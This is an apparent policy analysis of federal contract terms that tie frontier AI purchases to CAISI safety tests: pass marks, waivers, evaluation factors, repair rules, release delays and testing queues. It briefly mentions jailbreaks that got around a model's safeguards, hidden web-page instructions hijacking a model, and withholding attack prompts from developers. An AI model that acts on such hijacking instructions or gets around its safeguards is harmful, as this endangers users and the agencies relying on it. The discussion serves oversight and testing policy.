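To require safe models in a contract, the government must first decide what property to test. If it tests only capabilities, the most capable models may fail no matter how good their safeguards are. OpenAI's blueprint would have evaluators test the system as agencies would use it, with its safeguards in place. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) similarly asks whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm with its safeguards taken into account. This approach suits models that run on the developer's computers, but it is less suitable for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

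A pass-fail condition needs a pass mark. Salvador wants requirements that are specific, that a test can show have been met, and that together cover every serious danger. Aviation has many specific, testable requirements. For example, a twin-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet after takeoff must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. An equivalent for AI might be a maximum rate of harmful answers on a set of test questions. But Salvador warns that a list of precise requirements can miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety, and suggests that early rules rely more on broad principles. Broad principles would be difficult for bidders, who need to know before they bid whether their model qualifies. The pass mark should also allow for error, since the same model can score differently on two attempts.

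Bidders can plan for a pass mark only if the government publishes it. In an August letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), a group of senators asked the administration what public process and standards it used to decide which models to restrict, and argued that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models. Carson made a similar objection to the secret White House framework in Rocco's *Closed-door AI framework leaves public in the dark*, saying that a rulebook restrains companies only if outsiders know the rules. The government could publish the pass mark but keep the test questions secret, so that developers could not train a model on the answers.

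Someone must also decide whether the model has passed. The June executive order lets the NSA director both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes this arrangement because no outside expert could catch a mistake. A contract could separate these jobs by having CAISI run the test, another body set the pass mark, and the contracting officer apply the result. Anthropic's framework would limit officials further by letting an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own view of the danger. One option in the framework would also require the agency to go to court before imposing a penalty.

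The clause has to specify whether failing bars contract awards, use of the model, or both, and whether a bar on awards applies to the developer or only to the failed model. ARI's wording suggests a bar on awards to the developer. OpenAI's blueprint includes a bar on use and a limited bar on purchasing, but they apply only to models that have not had a recognized safety evaluation, so a model that was evaluated and did badly would not be barred.

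The clause must specify whether a model counts as having failed if CAISI runs out of time to test it. OpenAI would let developers release a model to the public if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a fixed extension instead. For government purchases, OpenAI would instead keep unevaluated models off government systems. Barring untested models is easier to justify for a purchase because the agency can use another model while it waits.

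A developer whose model fails should be able to repair it and try again. The clause would set a deadline for the retest and limit how many attempts CAISI must provide. Testers would have to explain the failure in enough detail for the developer to fix it, but if they handed over every successful attack prompt, the developer might block only those. The retest should therefore include new attacks of the same kind.

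Some agencies will want to use a failed model, perhaps to study it or defend a network against it. A waiver could allow this for a named purpose and a limited time, with a senior official's signature and a report to Congress. If waivers were easy to get, developers could expect to sell failed models and would have less reason to repair them. Officials would face strong pressure to grant waivers, because the president has told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available.

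A model that agencies already use may fail later, after an update, a new kind of attack or a higher pass mark. Anthropic's framework would allow limits on released models in extreme cases, and ARI would allow recalls. An agency that relies on a model to process benefit claims cannot always stop using it immediately, so the clause should require an immediate halt only for urgent dangers and otherwise give the agency time to move to another model.

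### The worked example under a gate

The hypothetical developer still sells $100 million of AI services a year to agencies and $20 billion to everyone else. It is also bidding for a new federal contract worth $30 million a year. This time the government has set a pass mark, which requires the safeguards to stop testers with little training in at least 95 percent of their attempts to attack a utility's control systems. On day 20, CAISI reports that the new model's safeguards stop only 70 percent. The developer's older model passed in the spring.

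If the award bar applies to the model, the contracting officer must reject an offer based on the new model, but the developer can offer its older one if the deadline for bids has not passed. If the bar applies to the developer, the developer loses the $30 million contract whichever model it offers. A rival with a less capable model that passed can win.

The developer's existing contracts contain no pass mark, but a use bar stops agency staff from running the new model. Staff continue with the older one, and the developer keeps most or all of its $100 million. If the developer retires the older model, agencies must find another supplier, and some may lose a service they depend on in the meantime.

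Neither bar stops the commercial release on day 31. Unless officials use export controls or some other power, the developer can sell the failed model to its other customers, and the water utilities face the same danger as under the access-only clause. Even losing the new contract and all its existing federal business would cut the developer's expected revenue by about 0.65 percent. Whether that would persuade it to wait depends on how much each week of delay would cost. Publishing the failure might add pressure if banks, insurers or state governments also refused to buy the model.

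Suppose the developer repairs the model by adding a stronger filter, and the safeguards stop 97 percent of attempts in a retest on day 45. Agencies can now use the model, and the developer can offer it for future contracts. But the developer could put the new filter only in a special government edition and leave the public version unchanged. Agencies would have a safer product, but an attacker could still buy the version that failed. To prevent this, the gate would have to apply to the version on general sale. The developer would then have to decide whether federal business was worth changing a product that earns 200 times as much from other customers.

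## Rules between access and a pass mark

In the worked example, weak safeguards had no contractual consequence under the access clause, but under the gate they could lose the developer a new $30 million contract. Other rules would give a bad result consequences without letting it decide the purchase. The table applies six of them to the gate example's result, in which the safeguards stopped 70 percent of attempts to attack a utility. They are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, though a heavily weighted evaluation factor can hurt a developer much more than having to write a letter.

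| Rule | What must happen after the 70 percent result | What officials can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Results shared with buyers | CAISI sends its findings to every agency that buys the model | Whether to do anything about them |
| Evaluation factor | The developer's bid scores lower | How much weight safeguards get, before bidding opens |
| Written reply | The developer answers each finding | Whether to keep buying after a poor answer |
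| Report before decision | The purchase waits until the report arrives | Whether to go ahead despite the report |
| Repair and retest | The developer fixes the flaw by a deadline and CAISI tests again | Whether to use the model in the meantime |
| Limits on use | Agencies keep the model away from certain tasks | Whether to use it for anything else |

### Telling buyers and scoring bids

Agency buyers generally cannot judge a frontier model's cyber abilities for themselves. Tillipman notes that they lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information. Under the access clause, one agency might block a model while another keeps using it only because nobody has shown the second agency the report. A duty to share would fix this with little effort, and it need not cover everything. An agency has to know that a model's safeguards fail against attacks on control systems, but it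 does not need the prompts that defeat them, which could leak.

CAISI's March 2026 agreement with GSA could lead to this kind of sharing but does not require it. According to NIST, the evaluation methods for USAi will cover a model's performance, security and functionality in the tasks that federal employees do. The two offices also plan guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments" and tools for measuring performance after deployment. Deployment here seems to mean an agency's rollout, so the model may already have been on public sale for months. NIST's announcement does not mention passing on CAISI's findings about unreleased models, and it attaches no score or penalty to any test. GSA could still post a short summary of CAISI's findings beside each model on USAi, where agencies choose between models.

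If a test result is an evaluation factor, the agency considers it when choosing a supplier. The solicitation has to list the factors and their relative importance, so bidders know roughly how much a bad result will hurt their chances. Suppose an agency gives 40 points for price, 40 for how well the model does the agency's work and 20 for safeguards, and two bidders offer the same price. The hypothetical developer's new model earns 38 points for its work and 14 for safeguards that stop 70 percent of attacks. A rival's less capable model earns 32 for its work and 19 for safeguards that stop 95 percent. The developer wins by one point despite its weaker safeguards. If the agency instead gives 30 points each for work and safeguards, and the scores change in proportion, the rival wins by three.

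Scoring avoids the sharp cutoff of a pass mark. A developer gains from each improvement, even beyond the level a pass mark would require, and the agency does not have to defend one exact number. But a very useful or very cheap model can win despite a serious danger. Scoring also works only if every bidder's model has taken the same test, and only when there is a competition, so an agency two years into a five-year contract has no bids to score.

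### Requiring the developer to reply

Requiring the developer to answer CAISI in writing takes little effort and leaves a record. A similar rule applies in transport safety, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order changes. When the board sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing, with reasons for any refusal. The board has long reported that recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. That figure includes companies, which do not have the secretary's duty to reply, so it is weak evidence that the duty leads to the changes.

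In the first worked example, the developer responded to CAISI's warning by saying that its monitoring would catch abusive users. A reply clause could require evidence for this claim, such as how many of the testers' attacks the monitoring had flagged and how quickly. If an attack later succeeded, the government would have a written record of what the developer knew and why it thought the model was safe to release. The developer's lawyers would know this, and might make the reply as vague as the clause allowed.

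OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint includes a duty like this, under which developers would evaluate severe risks, put safeguards in place and "explain why any residual risks are appropriately managed". They would also publish reports on how they decided to deploy a model. Khan objects that the developer would write both its own safety framework and the report, and would decide what to remove from the public version to protect security or trade secrets. The yearly independent audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan wants a fixed list of contents, a place to file the report, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a full confidential version for a regulator. A contract clause could supply most of this by requiring the developer to answer CAISI's findings and send CAISI the full reply.

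### The Pentagon's operational testing law

For four decades, a rule has required a test report before the Defense Department makes a major purchase, but the report does not have to be favorable. The current version, section 4171 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers the department's largest weapons programs. The manufacturer first builds a limited number of units, which the law calls low-rate initial production. Troops then test the weapon under realistic combat conditions, following a plan that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has approved in writing. The manufacturer's employees generally cannot take part in the test.

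The director then reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department cannot make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defense committees have the report. The law then allows the department to go ahead even if the director found that the weapon does not work.

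In 2013 the director's office found that the P-8A Poseidon, a Navy patrol aircraft built by Boeing, could hunt submarines effectively in a small area when its crew already had a rough location. But it was not effective at wide-area submarine searches or at intelligence and surveillance missions, which were a large part of what the Navy wanted it for. The department still approved full-rate production in January 2014, and the Navy planned to add missing abilities through upgrades.

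A critical report can still help stop a program. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun because operational tests showed that it added too little to existing defenses. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. The law did not require Weinberger to cancel the gun, but it made the test results hard to ignore.

An AI version of this rule could let an agency run a pilot with 500 employees and forbid a wider rollout until CAISI's report had reached the head of the agency and Congress. The clause would have to cap the size of the pilot. When the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already built about 1,000 of them in an earlier phase that was meant to be limited. An AI pilot could grow faster, because adding users doesn't require manufacturing anything.

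The law also gives the tester protections that CAISI lacks. Congress receives the report exactly as the secretary received it, with any comments from the secretary attached, so the secretary can disagree with a finding but cannot soften it. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director does not work for the officials who buy weapons. Similar rules for CAISI would partly address the fear that political staff might mute its findings, but they would not guarantee it enough staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational testing office roughly in half.

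OpenAI's blueprint belongs near this law on the scale because it requires a CAISI evaluation without making the result binding. Its rule for federal purchases is closer to the law, since only a missing evaluation would keep a model off government systems. Its rule for public releases is weaker than the Pentagon's because a developer wouldn't have to wait for a late report.

A rule of this kind can also produce a report with little in it. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure two of the blueprint's four main risks, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, and that the blueprint never defines "severe risk". CAISI could deliver its report on time and have almost nothing useful to tell a buyer about those two risks. The Pentagon's law partly addresses this by requiring the director to give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate. An AI clause should require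 the same opinion from CAISI, so that an official cannot treat a rushed test as a clean result.

### Repairs and limits on use

A repair rule requires the developer to fix what CAISI found. It doesn't require a pass mark to be set in advance for every danger, because CAISI can describe the particular flaw and ask for a remedy. In the worked example, the developer might have until day 60 to strengthen its safeguards against attacks on control systems, and agencies could keep using the model until then. Under a gate with a use bar, agencies would have to wait for the retest.

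Someone still has to decide how much repair is enough. If the safeguards go from blocking 70 percent of attacks to 80 percent, the developer has made a real effort, but one attack in five still gets through. The contract's drafters also have to decide what happens if the repair fails. Without a penalty, the developer can make a token change and move on. If failure ends the contract, the rule becomes a pass-fail test with a grace period. That grace period may be the rule's main attraction, since agencies would not lose a service they depend on because of one week of poor test results.

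Limits on particular uses are stronger because they take effect whether or not the developer responds. If testers found that instructions hidden in a web page could easily take control of a model, an agency could still let staff use it to summarize documents they had written themselves, but not to read outside email or make payments. Such limits suit AI better than a single verdict on the whole model, since the same flaw can be harmless in one job and disastrous in another. However, someone must enforce the limits, and employees often find new uses for a tool once they have it.

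The government already bases some of its testing rules on how AI is used. In an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must stop a high-impact use that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum sets no passing score, so each agency judges its own test results.

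A high score on a test of dangerous skills could even lead an agency to offer a model to more people. Tillipman notes that the June executive order directs CISA to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". Under a rule based on use, an agency could give such a model to the teams that defend networks and withhold it from staff who don't need it.

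### What federal terms attach to test results

GSA's contract clause on large language models comes closest of the current instruments to linking a purchase with government tests. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It let the government run its own automated tests at any time on the product federal staff were using, and it required the supplier to provide the tools. The government could keep its test questions and methods secret, and it could choose whether to share the results to help the supplier fix problems.

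The draft let the government suspend use of a product that did badly "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", but it set no standard or retest procedure. It also made a supplier pay reasonable decommissioning costs if an agency ended the contract for cause over the "Unbiased AI Principles", which required truthful and politically neutral answers. It attached no such cost to a failed safety test. The draft also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A supplier could have found that hard to reconcile with a safety test, since such tests often reward a model for refusing.

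GSA published a revised draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the government kept its right to run unannounced tests. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the broad license that had contained the ban on refusals. GSA also added written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end a contract for cause.

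GSA issued the final clause in late September. The clause temporarily departs from GSA's regulations, and the agency can use it while formal rulemaking continues. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from October 19. The government can still run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". But GSA changed the suspension term, which now lets the government stop using a model "at any time".

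That change lets an agency suspend a model whatever its test results, or without testing it at all, and the sentence on suspension no longer mentions anything a supplier could do to end the suspension. Suppliers did get a cap, set at 25 percent of the affected order, on what they might owe for decommissioning after a termination for cause. Because no test result triggers anything automatically, the final clause is closer to an access-only condition than to a pass-fail condition, although its tests come after an agency has started using the product.

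The clause does give the agency one chance to test a model before staff have to rely on it. When a supplier replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the idea to private buyers but warns that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. If another company controls the model, the supplier must pass on notice of the model's withdrawal within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. The successor will usually be on public sale by the time the agency gets it, so trying it then does not replace testing before release.

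Civil liberties groups also worry about the list of what the government may test for. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She feared that an agency could use the phrase to reject a supplier whose model gave answers the agency disliked. An evaluation factor or a limit on use would carry the same risk if GSA did not define the property being tested.

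The Energy Department has attached heavier consequences to similar requirements. Its *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), issued on May 8, carries out an OMB memorandum on the Unbiased AI Principles. According to Tillipman, the letter treats compliance as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and warns that a supplier that does not comply may lose the contract. This makes compliance somewhat like a pass-fail condition, but Tillipman mentions no test score that would determine whether a model complies, and a model could meet the principles and still help someone attack a water utility.

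National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the targets as companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. This could work against a testing rule, because a developer that responded to a bad test result by restricting what the military could do with its model might put its contracts at risk. Testing may get a larger role later, because the memorandum calls for a framework that includes "assurance", and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn that framework into contract requirements.

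### Whether an advantage becomes a requirement

Tillipman's June 2026 article gives opponents of a pass mark a reason to hesitate before accepting an evaluation factor as a compromise. She calls a minimum requirement a "floor" and an evaluation factor a "discriminator". She thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behavior to get the advantage before anyone has announced a mandate. She also argues that a discriminator can later become a floor.

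Her main examples are FedRAMP and CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for suppliers. Both became stricter over time, but neither began as a scoring advantage for bidders. OMB told agencies to use FedRAMP when it set up the program in 2011. Many defense suppliers already had to follow the underlying security standard before CMMC added inspections to check that they did. These cases show the government enforcing existing rules more firmly, but they are weaker evidence that a scoring advantage turns into a minimum requirement.

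Some preferences have lasted for decades without becoming requirements. Under the Buy American Act of 1933, an agency comparing bids adds a percentage to the price of foreign goods, usually 20 or 30 percent at civilian agencies and 50 percent at the Pentagon, so a foreign product can still win if it is cheap enough. The government has tightened the definition of a domestic product, and Congress has banned the Pentagon from buying most foreign food and clothing, but for many other goods the law is still a price preference.

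A rating of software companies is a closer comparison. In the late 1980s Carnegie Mellon University began developing the Capability Maturity Model for the Pentagon, to rate contractors from 1 to 5 on how well they manage software projects. In 1999 the Pentagon made level 3 its goal for contractors on its largest programs. Some solicitations have since required a rating, but a rating never became a government-wide minimum. In GSA's 2023 OASIS+ competition for professional services, a rating under the model's successor still earned bidders extra points.

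The recent history of GSA's own clause is also evidence against a steady trend toward stricter rules. After two rounds of comments, GSA removed most of the March draft's language on unbiased AI. Will reports that Tillipman herself greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Suppliers can sometimes get a requirement relaxed, particularly when nobody can say how to meet it.

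A preference probably stays a preference when making it a requirement would exclude too many good suppliers. If agencies could buy only American goods, for example, they would pay more and sometimes find nothing to buy. By contrast, a requirement to take part in CAISI's testing would exclude few of the models that agencies most want, because five leading developers had agreements with the center by May 2026. A preference for developers that take part would also do little to separate those five from one another, so an agency could easily turn it into a requirement. Tillipman's prediction is plausible on this point, and her concern that the requirement might rest on a classified threshold makes it more serious.

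But that requirement would be an access-only condition. An agency that went further and set a minimum test score might have to reject the most capable model on the market, and its own staff would object. The Capability Maturity Model never became a general minimum, even though a contractor could reach level 3 by improving its paperwork and management. A frontier developer might need months of research to raise a safety score, with no certainty of success. Tillipman's argument therefore gives opponents of compulsory testing good reason to resist an advantage for taking part, but much less reason to expect a scored result to become a pass mark.

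## How much each rule would delay commercial releases

Opponents of government testing warn that it will delay new models. Testing can delay a release in three ways. The model may have to wait while testers finish with another company's model. The testers then need time with it, which is the access window. If the model does badly, the developer may have to fix it and submit it for a retest.

Whether a rule delays a commercial release depends on what it forbids the developer to do until testing is over. A contract that requires testing "before deployment" delays the commercial launch. If the contract bars only government use, the developer can launch on its planned date and let CAISI test the model afterward. A pass-fail rule that bars only government use can therefore delay the public release less than an access-only clause that requires testing before deployment. The table shows what each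 rule would delay.

| Rule | Access window | Wait for a tester | Repair and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access clause with a fixed closing date | Launch | Nothing, but testers get less time | Nothing |
| Access clause under which the launch waits until CAISI finishes | Launch | Launch | Nothing |
| Award bar or use bar, with testing allowed after launch | Federal business | Federal business | Federal business |
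| Bar on releasing the model to anyone until it passes | Launch | Launch | Launch |

The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for approval before release, so it belongs in the last row for any developer that wants federal contracts.

Federal buyers already have a use bar of this kind for encryption, since agencies must generally use products that NIST has validated. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) follows the case of OpenSSL, an encryption library used in many products. OpenSSL added methods designed to withstand quantum computers in April 2025, and NIST validated the federal version about 19 months later, in November 2026. Browsers and other commercial products went ahead without validation, so the use bar delayed only the government and its suppliers. Even after validation, agencies depend on each supplier to build the new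 version into its product. Hurst points out that an organization can therefore face a deadline for adopting the new methods while the products it uses still lack validation.

### The canceled signing and the 30-day window

In May 2026 the length of the access window was part of a dispute around the White House. A draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Trump said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. He thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

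David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned him that morning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke with Trump shortly before the cancellation. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites Politico's report that Sacks worried voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the order. The industry was divided, as Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored the order.

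Sacks was objecting to a voluntary scheme. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but the leaked draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein examined let developers decline it and included a disclaimer against licensing. A person in the industry also told Axios that the longer window might stop a developer from sharing the model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

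On June 2, Trump privately signed a revised order that cut the limit to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts.

Both limits were maximums, so a developer could take part by handing over a model for a week. But a full 90 days would have been very long by the industry's standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, 84 days after Fable 5. A developer that used the draft's full 90 days might have had its next model ready before the last one was on sale. Even 30 days is more than a third of either gap.

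### Complaints from smaller developers

The large developers can plan around the voluntary framework because the White House has briefed them on it. The document was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Semafor expected the choice of whether to opt in to be complicated for companies without a briefing, which would have to decide whether to delay a launch before they knew the terms.

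Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that they feared customers would turn to closed models that looked "government-approved". The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers therefore avoid a delay, but they cannot offer buyers whatever reassurance a review provides. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

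Two of the reported terms would lengthen the delay for every developer. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the review would come at the end of the schedule, when the developer has little other work left. The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the review. If so, the developer could not use those weeks for its own final tests, and most of the 30 days would be added to its schedule.

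### How long tests take now

CAISI's published testing times are much shorter than 30 days. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect such times, mostly from developers' own documents. CAISI had a week to test Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute had eight days. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, CAISI again had a week and the British institute had three working days. These cases may not be typical, because many developers never disclose how long testers get. But a test of about a week can run while a developer prepares its launch, without delaying the release.

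The tests are short partly because developers decide how much time to give. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers say they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most of the serious risks covered. A contract that guaranteed 30 days would be close to that standard, but it would also give CAISI about three weeks more than developers have recently allowed.

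Officials caused two longer delays in the summer of 2026 without using a contract. On June 26, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration's approval for a broad launch became public twelve days later, on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

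The other case involved a repair. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and the government restricted it on June 12 over a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the model returned on July 1, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Customers lost access for 19 days. This is the nearest real example of a repair and retest, but it is only one case, and Anthropic was under unusual pressure to finish quickly. A fault that required retraining the model could take much longer to fix.

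### When testers fall behind

CAISI does not publish a waiting list, but NIST publishes one for encryption products. An outside laboratory tests each product, and NIST then reviews the laboratory's work. Early in 2026, the 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). An AI developer might replace its model three or four times in that period.

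Most of that time can pass before the review starts. An Amazon security module was in the process for 377 days, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that tracks these products. It spent 329 of those days waiting for a reviewer, 25 under review and 23 in the exchange of comments that follows. An Intel module tracked by sec-certs spent 250 of its 341 days waiting.

The program has since made progress, despite losing staff. FedRAMP (2026) counted 285 modules in active review in July. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 182 on November 24, and only 12 of the 174 it named were waiting for a reviewer. About 70 were in the comment stage, when laboratories answer reviewers' questions and sometimes run more tests. One of these, from SafeLogic, had been in the process for six months, since its submission on May 19 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC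 Submitted to CMVP*). More reviewers would not shorten this stage much if the laboratory or the supplier is slow to respond, nor would they much shorten a delay caused by a developer repairing a model.

CAISI would handle far fewer products, but a small center can build up a long queue even when it seems to have enough staff. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and CAISI has two teams, each of which takes 30 days on average to test a model. Testing would fill 600 of the teams' 730 combined days, or about 82 percent of their time. But launches are unevenly spaced. If models arrive at random and test times follow an exponential distribution, with many short tests and a few very long ones, the average model waits about 62 days before its test begins.

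This result comes from a standard queueing formula, which divides the chance that both teams are busy, here about 0.74, by their spare capacity. The two teams can complete 2/30, or 0.0667, tests a day and receive 20/365, or 0.0548, so their spare capacity is 0.0119 tests a day. Dividing 0.74 by 0.0119 gives an average wait of about 62 days. If every test takes exactly 30 days, the average wait is about half as long, because no unusually long test holds up the models behind it.

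The wait depends heavily on the number of teams, the length of tests and how many models fail. A third team would cut the 62-day wait to about six days. If tests took a week on average, as CAISI's recent ones did, models would wait only a few hours with two teams. But if one model in five failed and needed another 30-day test, the two teams would have 720 days of work a year and 730 days to do it in, and a backlog could take years to clear. A rule that holds up launches until models pass could therefore delay a developer whose model would pass on its first test, because CAISI was busy retesting a rival's.

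Random arrivals are a simplifying assumption. The queue would be shorter if developers booked their tests months ahead, and longer if they rushed to answer a rival's launch. Twenty models a year is realistic, since six came out in the three-month span that Frazier and Rozenshtein mention.

### What a delay would cost the developer

The hypothetical developer from the earlier examples earns $20 billion a year from commercial customers and $100 million from agencies. Suppose a new model would account for 10 percent of the commercial sales, or $2 billion a year. Each week of delay would then cost about $38 million in sales, so a delay of about 18 days would cost as much as the developer earns from agencies in a year.

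On these figures, a 14-day window would cost the developer about $77 million if it delayed the launch by the full 14 days. The 30 days in the signed order would cost about $165 million, and the 90 days in the draft about $495 million. A developer that cared only about sales would accept the 14-day window but give up its federal business to avoid either longer one. A 62-day wait for a tester would add another $340 million.

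In the gate example, holding the launch for two weeks until the repaired model passed would have cost about $77 million, too much to justify for the new $30 million contract. The developer would have had a reason to wait if it also stood to lose its existing federal sales, for a total of $130 million a year.

The real cost of a delay could be much lower, because many customers would keep paying for the older model and buy the new one when it arrived. It could also be higher if a rival launched first and took those customers. A developer that released four such models a year would have to spread its 18 days across all of them, leaving less than five days for each, which may be the strongest reason to expect large developers to resist a long window. A company that earned a tenth of its revenue from agencies would accept a much longer delay.

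### Ways to limit the delay

A fixed deadline, like the closing date in the access clause, is the most direct way to keep a review from delaying a launch. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has said reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks".

In the queue example, suppose the deadline falls 30 days after submission and the testers use all the time they can get. About half the models would arrive while both teams were busy and would get less than a full test. On average, CAISI would have about 24 days with each model. Losing an average of six days of testing seems reasonable if it avoids an average wait of a month or two. But only models that arrived in busy periods would lose testing time, and a developer that feared the results could submit its model during a busy period.

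The deadline need not apply to agencies, which could keep using the older model until CAISI finished testing. If that took too long, the government could give provisional clearance. In June 2024, NIST began granting two-year interim validations to encryption modules that had been waiting since before 2024, and it says these validations have greatly sped up its work. FedRAMP also lets cloud companies use a module before its validation is complete if they record it as an open vulnerability. An agency could use a new model for low-risk work during the test.

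A deadline also needs a clear starting point. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, reviewers first check each encryption submission and may send it back for changes before the full review. CAISI would need a similar check with a time limit, because officials could otherwise postpone a launch by repeatedly calling the submission incomplete. The developer should have to give testers enough computing capacity. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection and quickly reach its usage cap.

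Testing alongside the developer's own work could save more time than shortening the testing window. METR, an independent evaluator, tested a version of GPT-5 while OpenAI was still preparing the launch. It received the model on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release, and sent preliminary results on August 1. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside tests to start earlier, during training, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before any customer has it.

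An early test would miss any changes the developer made to the model afterward. To catch them, CAISI could spend three weeks on an early version and then five days checking the final one. In the incentive example, those five days would cost at most $27 million, compared with $165 million for a 30-day window that started once the model was finished. The White House reportedly prefers launch-ready models, which would rule out testing an early version.

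More testers would also help, provided they share the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. It would place them between the developers and the agencies that make the decision, which it acknowledges would take more time. If the centers instead ran some of CAISI's tests, they could act as the third team in the queue example.

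Exempting small updates would shorten the queue without new staff. If 8 of the 20 models were exempt, the average wait would fall from 62 days to about 10. The James Madison Institute backs Ball and Frazier's test of "materially new capabilities", but that test leaves much to the developer's judgment, and the version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.5 by about two months, and the government still thought it dangerous enough to restrict. CAISI could instead run a short set of automated tests on every update and exempt those whose scores had barely changed.

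## Whether the tests can support a pass or fail decision

Waiting for a test is worthwhile only if the test can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. A pass-fail condition depends on this much more than an access-only condition does. A contracting officer who doubts a result can ask for a second opinion or look at other evidence under an access-only condition, but has to act on the result under a pass-fail condition. A mistake by the testers then keeps a safe model out of government or lets a dangerous one in.

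### How errors add up

Suppose developers submit 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, to a test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. At these invented rates, the test would classify nearly 90 percent of the models correctly. On average, it would fail 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and pass 1 dangerous model. Only about 30 percent of the models that fail would be dangerous, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

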